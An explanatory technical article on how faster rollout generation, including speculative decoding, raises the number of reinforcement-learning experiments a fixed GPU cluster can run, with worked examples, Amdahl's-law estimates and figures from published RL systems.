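# How far AI-made gains in rollout efficiency raise the number of reinforcement-learning experiments a fixed cluster can run

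## What does a reinforcement-learning experiment on a language model consist of?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own graded output. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and an update to the model's weights makes the better ones more probable. Developers apply RL after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. The pretraining corpus exists before training starts, but in RL the model has to keep generating new data throughout the run, because every update changes the model and makes its earlier attempts out of date. This generation takes up much of the hardware's time, so how fast a cluster generates text strongly affects how many RL experiments a research group can finish on it.

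The *policy* is the current version of the model being trained, and a *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. Models read and write text in *tokens*, each a short word or part of a longer one. Most runs use two programs side by side. A *serving engine*, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the rollouts, and a *learner* computes the updates. As *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) explains, generation benefits from software built for fast inference, while the training stages mostly need memory for intermediate results.

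### One training step

A common template for RL on reasoning tasks is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second full-size network, the critic, to predict how well the policy will score. GRPO drops the critic and compares each rollout with others on the same prompt. Dropping the critic saves close to half of a run's memory, according to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide based on runs with one or a few GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation).

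Take one math problem and a group of eight rollouts. The serving engine samples eight solutions, which differ because the choice of each token is partly random, and it stores the probability that the policy gave to every token it chose. A short program then checks the eight final answers and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose two are right. The average reward is 0.25, and each rollout's *advantage* is its distance from that average, divided by the spread of the group. In the notation of *GeneralThinker* (2026),

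$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{r_j - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_j$ is the reward of rollout $j$, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Here $\sigma_r$ is 0.43, so the two right solutions get +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, including the sensible early steps of a solution that went wrong at the end.

Next, the learner runs the current policy over the finished rollouts to recompute the probability of every token. It divides each new probability by the stored one, and the update pushes this ratio up where the advantage is positive and down where it is negative. GRPO limits this push, typically to about 20% either way, a method it takes from PPO. For example, a token in a correct solution gets no further push once its probability has risen from 0.50 at generation to 0.60.

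The ratio should start at exactly 1 and drift only because the learner may make several small updates from one batch. But it can be slightly off from the start, because the serving engine and the learner can give the same token different probabilities under identical weights. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this *training-inference mismatch*, which becomes important when engineers change the engine to make it faster.

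The learner then computes the gradient, updates the weights and sends them to the serving engine. In the simplest arrangement, each stage waits for the previous one to finish. For instance, the example code in *ThunderSync* (2026) doesn't start a new batch until every copy of the engine has confirmed the new weights. Other designs allow some *policy lag*, meaning that they keep generating rollouts with slightly old weights. Verma treats the transfer of weights as part of the algorithm, because an engine stuck on old weights produces rollouts from an outdated model and the loss doesn't reveal the problem.

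If all eight rollouts in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, though it takes as much compute to generate as any other group of the same length. Verma's first serious run used a task that was far too hard for the model, and the reward was exactly zero for 156 steps. To allow for such groups, the Mellum2 developers generate roughly one and a half times as many responses as they need and discard the groups that are all right or all wrong.

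A real step does all this for many prompts at once. Checking answers usually takes little compute, and the advantages take only a few arithmetic operations. The recomputation and the update take more, but they process whole rollouts in parallel. Generation was by far the slowest stage in Verma's runs. It need not determine the length of the whole step, because a system can begin scoring finished rollouts while longer ones are still running, as Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*.

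### Why generation is slow

A serving engine works in two phases. In *prefill*, it can process all of the prompt's tokens in one parallel pass because they are already available. In *decode*, it produces the answer one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. Extra hardware cannot remove that dependency within a rollout. Under ordinary decoding, a 10,000-token solution takes about 10,000 sequential passes through the model.

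Each pass uses information about all the earlier text. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which later tokens use through an operation called attention. These vectors do not change afterwards, so the engine stores them in the *KV cache* and processes only the newest token at each pass. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the entire text for every new token. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that the cache for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, takes up 327,680 bytes of memory per token, or 42 GB for one sequence of 128,000 tokens.

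Most decoding time goes to moving data. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it does very little arithmetic with each one. An Nvidia H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it has to perform about 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, while decoding a single sequence requires only about one.

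For a model with 8 billion parameters, which occupies 16 GB at 16-bit precision, those figures imply 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.016 milliseconds to do the sums. The ceiling is then about 210 tokens a second. Our 10,000-token solution takes at least 48 seconds, and the arithmetic units stand idle for more than 99% of it. (This is simple arithmetic from the chip's specifications, and it leaves out the reading of the KV cache, which makes things worse.)

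Engineers call such work *memory-bound*, and they call work limited by arithmetic *compute-bound*. Prefill is compute-bound except for very short prompts. The learner's pass over finished rollouts resembles prefill because every token is already known. Recomputing a token's probability therefore takes much less time than generating the token, even though the two require a similar number of multiplications.

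The standard remedy is to decode many sequences together. Each reading of the weights then serves the whole batch, and throughput rises with batch size until arithmetic becomes the limit. For the parts of the model that use weights, *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts that point at 240 sequences on Google's TPU v5e chip. Singh's figure for the H100 is about 295. RL suits large batches because a step with, for example, 64 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt has 512 sequences to generate, and no user is waiting for any of them.

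A bigger batch spreads the reading of the weights over more sequences, but each sequence adds its own KV cache, so attention stays memory-bound at any batch size. The textbook calculates theoretical maxima for Llama 2-13B on eight TPU v5e chips with 8,192 tokens of context, first with the model's own cache and then with a hypothetical cache one fifth the size.

| Sequences decoded together | Tokens per second, original cache | Tokens per second, cache one fifth the size |
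|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 240 |
| 8 | 659 | 1,429 |
| 16 | 788 | 2,212 |
| 64 | 923 | 3,757 |
| 240 | 964 | 4,529 |

Going from 1 sequence to 240 multiplies throughput by less than 5 with the original cache and by almost 19 with the smaller one. Most of the throughputs in the original column also can't be achieved, because the original caches fill the chips' 128 GiB of memory at around 16 sequences.

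Long rollouts have the same effect as large caches. For Llama-3-70B, Singh calculates that cache traffic overtakes weight traffic at about 13,400 tokens of context when 32 sequences run together, and at only 1,700 tokens when 256 do. At 128,000 tokens, no batch size brings decode close to being compute-bound. These numbers come from model and chip specifications, not measurements, but they agree with the textbook's reasoning. Increasing the batch size until arithmetic is the limit is therefore a fair rule for short answers, but memory is likely to remain the limit for reasoning models that write tens of thousands of tokens per attempt.

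### Agentic rollouts

The description so far assumed one prompt and one answer. An agent works in turns. The model writes a command, outside software executes it, and the model continues after receiving the result as text. A rollout then covers the entire exchange, up to the final score. On a coding task, the model might open several files, edit one, run the test suite, read the failures and edit again, with a reward that depends only on whether the tests pass at the end.

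Each tool result needs its own prefill and is added to the model's context, so the context and the KV cache grow with every turn. Chip utilization also plummets while an agent executes code, queries a database or waits for a web search, according to Google's account of its post-training library Tunix. Tunix uses that time to generate tokens for other rollouts.

That keeps the chips busy, but the paused rollout's cache is still in memory. A Llama-3-70B rollout paused at 50,000 tokens holds about 16 GB of cache, by Singh's per-token figure. The engine can keep the cache, or free the memory and repeat the prefill when the tool returns. Xu (2026), in a guide to RL systems, lists three constraints that dominate the time of a GRPO step: the location of cached data, the wait for the last rollout of a group, and the wait for fresh weights.

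A coding rollout also needs an environment, an isolated computer on which to execute commands, and a large run needs many of them at once. Generating text faster does not shorten the time it takes to run a test suite there. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on starting these environments, keeping them apart, and recovering when a tool fails or loses its state partway through.

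### From runs to experiment capacity

A run is one complete training, from a starting model to a final evaluation. Researchers compare runs that may differ in the learning algorithm or its settings, the reward, the training tasks, the size or family of the starting model, or how they divide their compute. Cheng and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues summarize, fixed the compute budget and asked how to split it among problems per batch, rollouts per problem and number of updates.

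Even a simple question takes several runs. To learn whether partial credit in the reward helps, a researcher needs at least one run with it and one without. A single pair is rarely enough, because chance affects both results. The random seed, a number that initializes a run's random choices, influences the order of the problems and the tokens the policy samples. Early chance differences can persist, because the first updates shape the policy that generates all later rollouts. Careful comparisons therefore repeat each variant with several seeds.

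Settings also interact, so a learning rate that suits one reward may work poorly with another. Testing every combination of two rewards and two learning rates with three seeds takes 12 runs, and repeating the comparison at a second model size brings the total to 24. Other runs are needed only because an earlier one failed. Verma, for example, debugged the reward of a single search agent across five versions.

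How many such runs fit on a cluster is its *experiment capacity*:

$$\text{experiment capacity} = \frac{\text{available GPU-hours}}{\text{GPU-hours per run}}$$

with the run's design and the quality of the resulting model held fixed. A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, busy or idle, so time spent waiting for tools counts in full.

*PertReason* (2026), a project on reasoning about cell biology, uses GRPO training with eight rollouts per prompt on 16 Nvidia A100 GPUs. One epoch takes under ten hours, or at most 160 GPU-hours. Suppose a run consists of three epochs of 160 GPU-hours each, for a total of 480. In 30 days the 16 GPUs supply 11,520 GPU-hours, enough for 24 runs, as in the comparison above, if every run uses the same amount. If engineers reduce each run by a fifth, to 384 GPU-hours, the GPUs can complete 30 runs in the same month, a quarter more.

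The definition includes the two conditions because the easiest way to reduce a run's compute is to turn it into a different run. Sampling four rollouts per problem instead of eight halves the generation work. But if the policy solves a given problem one time in ten, the chance that every rollout in the group fails, leaving the policy nothing to learn from, rises from 43% to 66%. The policy then learns from fewer of the run's problems, so the run should not be counted as an additional experiment of the same kind.

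*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) holds the experimental design fixed. It gives every configuration 4,096 updates with a batch size of 32 and the same rollout budget, and it times generation and optimization together on the same type and number of GPUs. Model quality still has to be checked separately, because the method under test generates rollouts in four large blocks and trains on each block for 1,024 updates. Many rollouts therefore come from a policy much older than the one being trained, and the faster run counts towards capacity only if its final model is as good as an ordinary run's.

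## How much of an experiment is rollout generation, and how many more runs can faster generation allow?

Doubling the speed of generation less than doubles the number of runs a cluster can complete, because the other stages take as long as before. The gain depends on the *generation share*, the fraction of an RL step's time or compute spent producing rollouts. Published shares range from a third to more than 90%. Some are fractions of elapsed time and others of the hardware, and the two can differ widely for the same run.

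### What the published shares measure

In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) timed every stage of the training step. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on math problems with GRPO, using 32 GB200 GPUs. Generation took 72% of the step for a model that could already reason at length and 66% for a base model that was still learning to. The paper summarizes this range as 65–72%.

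*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes SpecActor, a rollout system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance. The paper puts rollout at 75–80% of training time in its introduction and at 70–80% in its later analysis of typical jobs. In a run with a 32-billion-parameter model, about half of all GPU time was spent waiting for the slowest worker during rollout. If rollout took 75% of that run, the GPUs were producing tokens for only about a quarter of it.

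The highest and least direct figure comes from *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), which says generation typically takes over 90% of runtime but cites a 2025 paper on the training framework OpenRLHF for this. An earlier version of that paper, *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), gave 80% for Llama 2-7B on Nvidia A100s. Its own stage timings imply less than that, at 47–61% with OpenRLHF and 33–75% with an older framework, DeepSpeed-Chat, depending on model size. *RLHFSpec* (2025), also citing earlier work, gives more than 68.4% for RL from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model of people's preferences supplies the reward.

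Other developers report how they divide their GPUs when generation and learning run on separate machines. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, lists 20 nodes (servers with several GPUs each) for generation and 8 for learning with the 32-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, it lists 7 nodes for generation and 2 for learning. The runs in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) used 16 GPUs for generation and 8 for learning. The company Reflection configured up to 8,576 GPUs for generation and 1,920 for learning, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

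| Source | Workload | Quantity | Generation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iso and colleagues | Math, 8B models | Step time | 66% and 72% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Typical jobs at a large company | Training time, with waiting | 70–80% |
| Zhou and colleagues | General claim, cited from OpenRLHF | Runtime | Over 90% |
| *RLHFSpec* | RLHF with four models | Execution time | Over 68.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | RLHF, 7B–70B, OpenRLHF | Time for 1,024 prompts | 47–61% |
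| Hu and colleagues | RLHF, 7B–70B, DeepSpeed-Chat | Time for 1,024 prompts | 33–75% |
| *Olmo 3* | Reasoning, 32B and 7B | Reserved nodes | 71% and 78% |
| *Instella-MoE Technical Report* | Responses up to 16K tokens | Reserved GPUs | 67% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Mostly agentic tasks | Configured GPUs | 82% |

(The percentages for Hu and colleagues and for the three hardware splits are simple arithmetic from the published timings and GPU counts.)

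### Why the shares differ

Response length probably explains much of the spread in generation's share, because each token adds sequential steps to generation, as Besta and colleagues derive. In Nvidia's base-model run, generation time rose sharply over the first hundred or so training steps as the model went from short outputs to long reasoning. Measuring only the first few steps of such a run would understate generation's share for the rest of it. The Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per rollout, with a limit of 32,000, so one would expect generation to take a large share there.

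The share of a run spent on generation also depends on the algorithm. The runs that Hu and colleagues timed used PPO with a critic, a reward model and a reference model, so they had more work outside generation than GRPO runs on math problems.

Changing the baseline software can raise or lower generation's share of the time. For Llama 2-7B, switching from DeepSpeed-Chat to OpenRLHF, which generates with vLLM, cut generation from 590 seconds to 263 and its share from 69% to 56%. A very high share can therefore be a sign of an untuned generator. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the same switch raised the share from 33% to 50% because OpenRLHF shortened the other stages by a larger factor than generation. It is therefore a mistake to combine a generation speedup measured against slow software with a share measured on fast software.

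Generation's share of a run also depends on whether it is measured in GPU-hours or elapsed time. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run reserved 71% of its nodes for generation. But the learner spent 75% of its time waiting for data, so its 8 nodes did only 2 nodes' worth of work, and generation made up 20/22, or 91%, of the time that nodes were busy. (The developers put the ratio of inference to training at about 5 for this run, but their own numbers give 10. The same calculation reproduces their figure of 14 for the 7-billion-parameter run.) The share of elapsed time was higher still. In a run that the developers call broadly representative, generation was active for all 1,000 seconds of a step, while the learner worked for 125 of them.

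So a table could list the same kind of run as 71%, 91% or 100%. All three figures are correct, but only some of them can be used to predict how many more runs fit on the cluster.

### Agentic runs

The time shares above come mostly from tasks with one prompt and one answer. In an agentic run, rollouts also include time spent waiting for tools, so rollout time is only an upper bound on the time a better generator could reduce.

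Even the model's own part of the rollout includes prefill (processing input tokens) as well as decoding. Reflection's engineers found that uncached input tokens outnumbered output tokens through much of the Beam run, although the KV cache covered more than 94% of the input. For example, if an agent has a history of 50,000 tokens and the cache covers 94% of it, 3,000 tokens still need prefill before the next command, which may be only 200 tokens long. Weight updates add to this work, because the engine recomputes the earlier context under the new weights at the next turn.

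The engineers caution that these token counts don't measure relative compute use, and decoding may still have taken most of the time because it is slower per token. But a method that speeds up only decoding, such as speculative decoding, will affect less of an agentic run than Beam's 82% suggests.

In a hypothetical run, rollouts take 80% of each step, and rollout time is 50% decoding, 20% prefill and 30% tool waits. Doubling decoding speed would make the step 1.25 times as fast. Treating all rollout time as decoding would overestimate the speedup at 1.67 times.

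Running other rollouts while some wait on tools, as Tunix does, helps only until the engines reach capacity. When Reflection's engineers raised the number of concurrent rollouts beyond that, each rollout took longer and total throughput did not improve. The GPU count also leaves out some of the work. The *Mellum2 Technical Report*, for example, describes running all answer checking on a separate cluster.

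### The ceiling on end-to-end speedup

Suppose a step takes time $T$, generation takes a share $s$ of it, and engineers make generation $k$ times as fast. The other stages still take $(1-s)T$, and generation now takes $sT/k$. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

$$\text{end-to-end speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup from making one part of a process faster. As $k$ grows, $s/k$ shrinks towards zero and the overall speedup approaches its ceiling of $1/(1-s)$. The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that speeding up one doesn't change how long the others take.

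Iso and colleagues at Nvidia ran the same training with ordinary decoding and with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens for the policy to check. The table gives mean seconds per step.

| Model and decoding | Loading data | Weight transfer and preparation | Generation | Recomputing probabilities | Training | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, ordinary | 0.3 | 2.1 | 133.6 | 17.9 | 31.4 | 185.3 |
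| Reasoning model, speculative | 0.2 | 1.6 | 87.0 | 18.1 | 30.5 | 137.4 |
| Base model, ordinary | 0.2 | 1.9 | 100.0 | 17.8 | 31.3 | 151.2 |
| Base model, speculative | 0.2 | 2.1 | 56.6 | 18.1 | 30.5 | 107.5 |

For the reasoning model, generation became 1.54 times as fast and the whole step 1.35 times as fast. For the base model, generation became 1.77 times as fast and the whole step 1.41 times as fast. The formula predicts whole-step speedups of 1.34 and 1.40. The measured speedups are slightly higher because the other stages also happened to run slightly faster.

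If generation had taken no time at all, the steps would still have lasted 51.7 and 51.2 seconds, so faster generation could make them at most about 3.6 and 3.0 times as fast. Returns diminish well before that point. Doubling generation speed in the original base-model run would make the step 1.49 times as fast. Doubling it after speculative decoding has been applied would make the step only 1.36 times as fast, because generation is by then 53% of the step.

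The 16-GPU cluster from the earlier example completes 24 runs a month. Making training steps 1.41 times as fast would raise that to 33 if runs consisted only of training steps. If start-up, evaluation and saving checkpoints took a tenth of the GPU-hours and got no faster, the number would be 32.

The next table applies the formula to other cases.

| Generation share | Generation 1.5× as fast | 2× | 4× | Free generation |
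|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 2.0 |
| 65% | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.95 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 1.36 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 1.43 | 1.82 | 3.08 | 10.0 |

The disagreement about generation's share of experiment time isn't very important when speedups are modest. If generation is 1.5× faster, a cluster can do 1.20 times as many runs with a 50% share and 1.43 times as many with a 90% share. At 4×, going from a 50% to a 90% share nearly doubles the number of runs, so anyone who forecasts large gains needs a good estimate of the share.

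Iso and colleagues also simulated much larger deployments. For synchronous training of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a 235-billion-parameter model, on 512 GPUs, they report that rollout speedups of 2.72, 4.07 and 6.49 times give end-to-end speedups of 1.70, 1.96 and 2.22 times, respectively. Solving the formula for $s$ recovers the share they assumed, which is 65% in each case. With that share, no generator could make the step more than about 2.9 times as fast.

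Their more generous headline projection pairs a rollout speedup of about 3.5 with an end-to-end speedup of about 2.5 for the same model in asynchronous training on 2,048 GPUs, which implies a generation share near 84%. With a 65% share, the same rollout speedup would give an end-to-end speedup of less than 1.9. They refer to the high generation share of frontier-scale models, and the share plausibly rises when a job spreads over more GPUs, since the longest rollouts don't get shorter. But they also explain that asynchronous training reduces the share that holds up the rest of the step. They present the simulated results as "opportunity envelopes" and ask readers to look at trends more than absolute values. The 2.5 is therefore a projection for favorable conditions, whereas 1.35 and 1.41 are measurements.

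### Separate pools for generation and learning

So far the stages took turns on the same GPUs. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation* describes this as the usual design of mainstream RLHF frameworks.

*Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) names veRL and RLHFuse as examples. When generation finishes sooner in such a system, the same GPUs move on to the next stage, so the time is saved without any further action.

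When generation and learning run at the same time on separate pools of nodes, the slower pool limits the run's speed. Suppose a run has 12 nodes for generation and 4 for learning, and both pools take equally long over each batch. If generation becomes twice as fast and the node counts stay the same, the generation nodes are idle half the time and the run finishes no sooner. But 6 generation nodes can now supply the 4 learner nodes, so the run needs 10 nodes instead of 16 and the cluster can support 1.6 times as many runs. The formula gives the same answer if $s$ is generation's share of GPU-hours, here 12/16, and $k$ is 2.

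That gain exists only if someone reassigns the freed nodes and there are enough of them for another run. A cluster of 160 nodes can go from 10 simultaneous runs to 16. A group with only 16 nodes would have 6 left over, too few for another run. It could give 10 nodes to generation and 6 to learning, which would make its one run 1.5 times as fast if the learner scales perfectly.

The way a system allocates GPUs can limit the gain from faster generation. The Mellum2 developers fix the split between training and generation GPUs when a run starts, so they can benefit from a faster generator only by changing the split for the next run. Instella-MoE's 16 generation GPUs form two engines of eight. Doubling their speed could free one engine, but at 1.5 times the speed the run would still need 11 GPUs, and so both engines, unless engineers resized them.

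Nvidia's asynchronous experiment also used 12 generation nodes and 4 training nodes, and it was already close to balanced, with the learner waiting 10.4 seconds per step for rollouts. Speculative decoding cut the wait to 0.6 seconds and the step from 75.0 to 60.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.24. The step shrank by 14.5 seconds but the wait by only 9.8, so something else in the step must also have improved. Under the same split of nodes, even faster generation could remove only the remaining 0.6 seconds of waiting, or 1% of the step, so any further gain has to come from moving nodes.

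The Olmo 3 run is the opposite case. Its learner worked for 125 seconds of each 1,000-second step, so doubling generation speed would cut the step to about 500 seconds and double capacity without reassigning any nodes. The developers calculate that generation would have to become more than eight times as fast before training was the bottleneck. An estimate based on the share of nodes reserved for generation, 71%, would give a gain of only 1.56 times from doubling. That estimate is too low because the learner's nodes stay reserved while they are idle, and faster generation reduces this idle time too. The idle time was hard to avoid because the developers had already given the learner about as few nodes as its memory needs allowed.

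### Finishing one run sooner and finishing more runs

Latency is how long one run takes. An improvement can change latency and experiment capacity by different amounts.

Olmo 3 reports a case in which the number of runs a cluster could complete rose more than the speed of each run. An early run took 14 days on 9 nodes to go through its training data once. After the developers improved how the system schedules rollouts and weight updates, the same amount of training took 7 days on 5 nodes. Each run took half as long and also needed fewer nodes, so it used 35 node-days instead of 126, and the same cluster could complete 3.6 times as many runs in a given period.

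The reverse can happen when a run is spread thinly over many GPUs, because adding GPUs makes the batches smaller without speeding up the generation of each token much. Cheng and colleagues found that doubling the GPUs for rollout made the whole run only 1.2–1.3 times as fast. If this doubled the run's total GPU count, each run used 54–67% more GPU-hours, so the cluster completed fewer runs even though each one finished sooner.

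*RLinf* (2025), a paper on a system for large-scale RL, reports a similar result. With a 7-billion-parameter model, generation took only 14% longer on 40 GPUs than on all 64. Generation on 40 GPUs therefore used 29% less GPU time, and the other 24 GPUs could do other work during that time.

So packing a thinly spread run onto fewer GPUs can recover part of the waste without any new technique. This affects how to interpret a speedup, as in an invented example where a faster generator helps more when batches are small.

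| | On 64 GPUs | On 32 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Duration before | 10 hours | 13 hours |
| GPU-hours before | 640 | 416 |
| Duration after | 5 hours | 9 hours |
| GPU-hours after | 320 | 288 |

A team that always uses 64 GPUs will measure a speedup of 2. But a team that wants as many runs as possible would have used 32 GPUs from the start. Its GPU-hours per run fall from 416 to 288, so it can do 1.44 times as many runs.

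Nvidia's projected 2.5 probably needs a reduction of this kind. The simulation spreads 4,096 rollouts over 2,048 GPUs, with 64 GPUs for each copy of the model. Iso and colleagues explain that smaller batches per copy leave the hardware more underused during the long tail, which gives speculative decoding more room to help. The projection compares two ways of decoding on the same 2,048 GPUs, but estimating capacity requires comparing them with several smaller runs side by side.

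GPU memory limits packing, because it must hold the weights and the KV caches. Latency also matters in itself when the result of one run determines the design of the next. The Olmo 3 developers write that their RL experiments were both long and expensive, which prevented them from testing the full range of datasets and algorithms. Instead, they tested single datasets over the first 500 to 1,000 steps and tested changes to the algorithm mainly on math.

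### Learning per sample

A faster run is only worth as much as what the model learns from it. Iso and colleagues use a simple decomposition for this, which they credit to Piché and colleagues:

$$\text{learning speed} = \text{throughput} \times \text{effectiveness}$$

Throughput is the amount of rollout and training work the system completes per unit of time, and effectiveness is how much useful learning signal the model gets from that work. If a change makes every step 1.5 times as fast but the model needs 20% more steps to reach the same score, learning speed rises by a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25. If the model needed 50% more steps, the gain would disappear.

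Speculative decoding should need no such discount, because it doesn't change the distribution of the policy's outputs. Nvidia's runs are consistent with this. The accuracy curves with and without speculation overlapped closely on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, rising from about 60% to 70% for the reasoning model and from about 3% to 33% for the base model. A test with so few problems could miss a small difference, though.

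Other methods do change what the model learns from. Asynchronous training introduces policy lag, and low-precision generation introduces a mismatch between training and inference. These methods should be compared by the GPU-hours needed to reach the same final score, rather than by the time per step. On the cluster that completes 24 runs a month, a 1.5× faster step would allow 36 runs if each run took the same number of steps, but only 30 if each run needed 20% more steps to reach the same score.

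## What does speculative decoding contribute?

Ordinary decoding needs one pass through the policy for every token. In speculative decoding, a faster *drafter* predicts the next few tokens and the policy checks them all in a single pass, so most passes yield more than one token. The rollouts still follow the policy's own distribution. In RL, the best-tuned systems make generation roughly 1.1 to 2.6 times as fast, but several teams have measured setups in which speculation made it slower.

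### Draft, check and resample

One speculation step goes as follows.

1. The drafter proposes $k$ tokens one after another, and the engine records the probability that the drafter gave to each.
2. The policy processes all $k$ tokens in one pass, as in prefill, which gives its own probabilities at every position.
3. Going from left to right, the engine accepts or rejects each drafted token at random, with a chance that depends on the two probabilities.
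4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining drafts and draws a replacement token.
5. If it accepts all $k$ drafts, it draws one more token from the policy's probabilities, which the same pass has already computed.

Pandey, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NgramRL*, give the standard rule. Let $p$ be the policy's probability for a drafted token and $q$ the drafter's. Then

$$\text{chance of acceptance} = \min(1,\; p/q)$$

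so the engine always accepts a token that the policy finds at least as likely as the drafter did. The replacement after a rejection comes from the difference $p - q$, computed for every possible token, with negative values set to zero and the rest rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that only three tokens can come next.

| Token | Drafter's probability | Policy's probability | Chance of acceptance | Output from accepted drafts | Output from replacements | Total output |
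|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The drafter proposes A too often, so the engine rejects A in 20% of all cases. It then picks B or C with equal chance, because the policy's probability exceeds the drafter's by 0.10 for both. The resulting probabilities match the policy's exactly, so a bad drafter wastes time but can't change what the policy learns from.

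The *acceptance length* is the average number of tokens per speculation step. If each of the $k$ drafts has the same chance $\alpha$ of acceptance, it equals $(1-\alpha^{k+1})/(1-\alpha)$. At the example's 80%, three drafts give 2.95 tokens per step and seven give 4.16. More than doubling the drafts yields only 41% more tokens because a late draft counts only if the engine has accepted all the earlier ones.

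A speculation step also takes longer than an ordinary pass. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed both for a 14-billion-parameter model in *EfficientRollout*. An ordinary pass took 20.3 milliseconds, drafting one token took 0.9, and checking four positions took 28.5. A step with three drafted tokens therefore took 31.2 milliseconds, 1.54 times as long as an ordinary pass, so speculation saved time only if the acceptance length was above 1.54.

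### How RL differs from ordinary serving

Over a few hundred RL training steps, changes in the policy may be a smaller problem for speculative decoding than they first seem. A company that serves a finished model can train a drafter once and keep using it, but each RL update moves the policy away from the model that the drafter learned to imitate. Pandey and colleagues therefore expect the acceptance length to fall. In the production workload that Cheng and colleagues studied for SpecActor, it stayed about the same over 200 training steps and 327,000 rollouts, even though they left the drafters unchanged. They suspect that many tokens are trivial to predict however good the policy becomes.

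Batch size is a more serious obstacle. Speculation relies on arithmetic capacity that ordinary decoding leaves idle, and a large batch already uses that capacity. With $k$ drafted tokens per sequence, a batch of $B$ sequences puts $B(k+1)$ tokens through each checking pass. On an H100, where arithmetic becomes the limit at about 295 tokens per pass, three-token drafts use up the spare capacity at around 74 sequences. This estimate ignores the KV cache, which would raise the number for long rollouts. Cheng and colleagues report that production jobs commonly start with 128 sequences per worker, and at that size speculation either did not speed up a 32-billion-parameter model or slowed it down.

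Memory is tight too, because the policy, the optimizer's data and the KV caches may all share the GPUs with the drafter.

Speculative decoding also helps because batches shrink during an RL step as the shorter rollouts finish. In one step of a run by Kim and colleagues with Llama 3.1-8B, 99% of the rollouts finished within 30 seconds, but the last one took 123 seconds. At 1,024 rollouts per step, that left about ten rollouts on eight GPUs for three quarters of the time. The GPUs then had plenty of spare computing capacity, and only faster decoding of those rollouts could shorten the wait.

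Earlier answers can also help predict later ones, because a run samples several answers to each prompt and may return to it many times. Pandey and colleagues trained models to write database queries and found that the rollouts from one pass through the data covered 48–96% of the text in the next. How much this helps depends on the number of passes, and Cheng and colleagues say that common training runs use each prompt only once or twice.

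### Nvidia's experiment with a trained drafter

The Nvidia runs described earlier, with Qwen3-8B models, drafted three tokens at a time using EAGLE-3, a small network that predicts upcoming tokens from the policy's internal states. The generation speedup depended on the drafter's training data. Iso and colleagues compared a drafter trained on general chat data with one trained on the math problems used in the RL run. The chat drafter made generation 1.19 times as fast for the reasoning model and 1.51 times as fast for the base model. The math drafter raised these figures to 1.53 and 1.77.

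The system can also update the drafter during RL. It trains the drafter on the internal states of the policy that the learner already computes for every rollout, and blocks the drafter's gradient from reaching the policy. These updates raised the chat drafter's speedups to 1.26× and 1.63× but made almost no difference to the math drafter. Good initial training data helped more than updating the drafter during RL.

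Longer drafts raised the acceptance length but lowered the speed. The table includes a rough estimate of the relative time per speculation step, calculated by dividing the acceptance length by the speedup.

| Model and drafts | Acceptance length | Generation speedup | Cost of a step, in ordinary passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 3 tokens | 3.32 | 1.77 | 1.9 |
| Base model, 5 tokens | 4.35 | 1.44 | 3.0 |
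| Base model, 7 tokens | 5.06 | 1.21 | 4.2 |
| Reasoning model, 3 tokens | 2.77 | 1.53 | 1.8 |
| Reasoning model, 5 tokens | 3.23 | 0.84 | 3.8 |
| Reasoning model, 7 tokens | 3.48 | 0.71 | 4.9 |

For the reasoning model, drafting seven tokens per step instead of three increased the acceptance length (the average number of tokens produced per step) by 26%, but made each step take about 2.7 times as long. The 2.7 figure is approximate because acceptance length is averaged over all rollouts, while the longest rollouts determine the time. Acceptance length is therefore a poor measure of speed when draft lengths differ.

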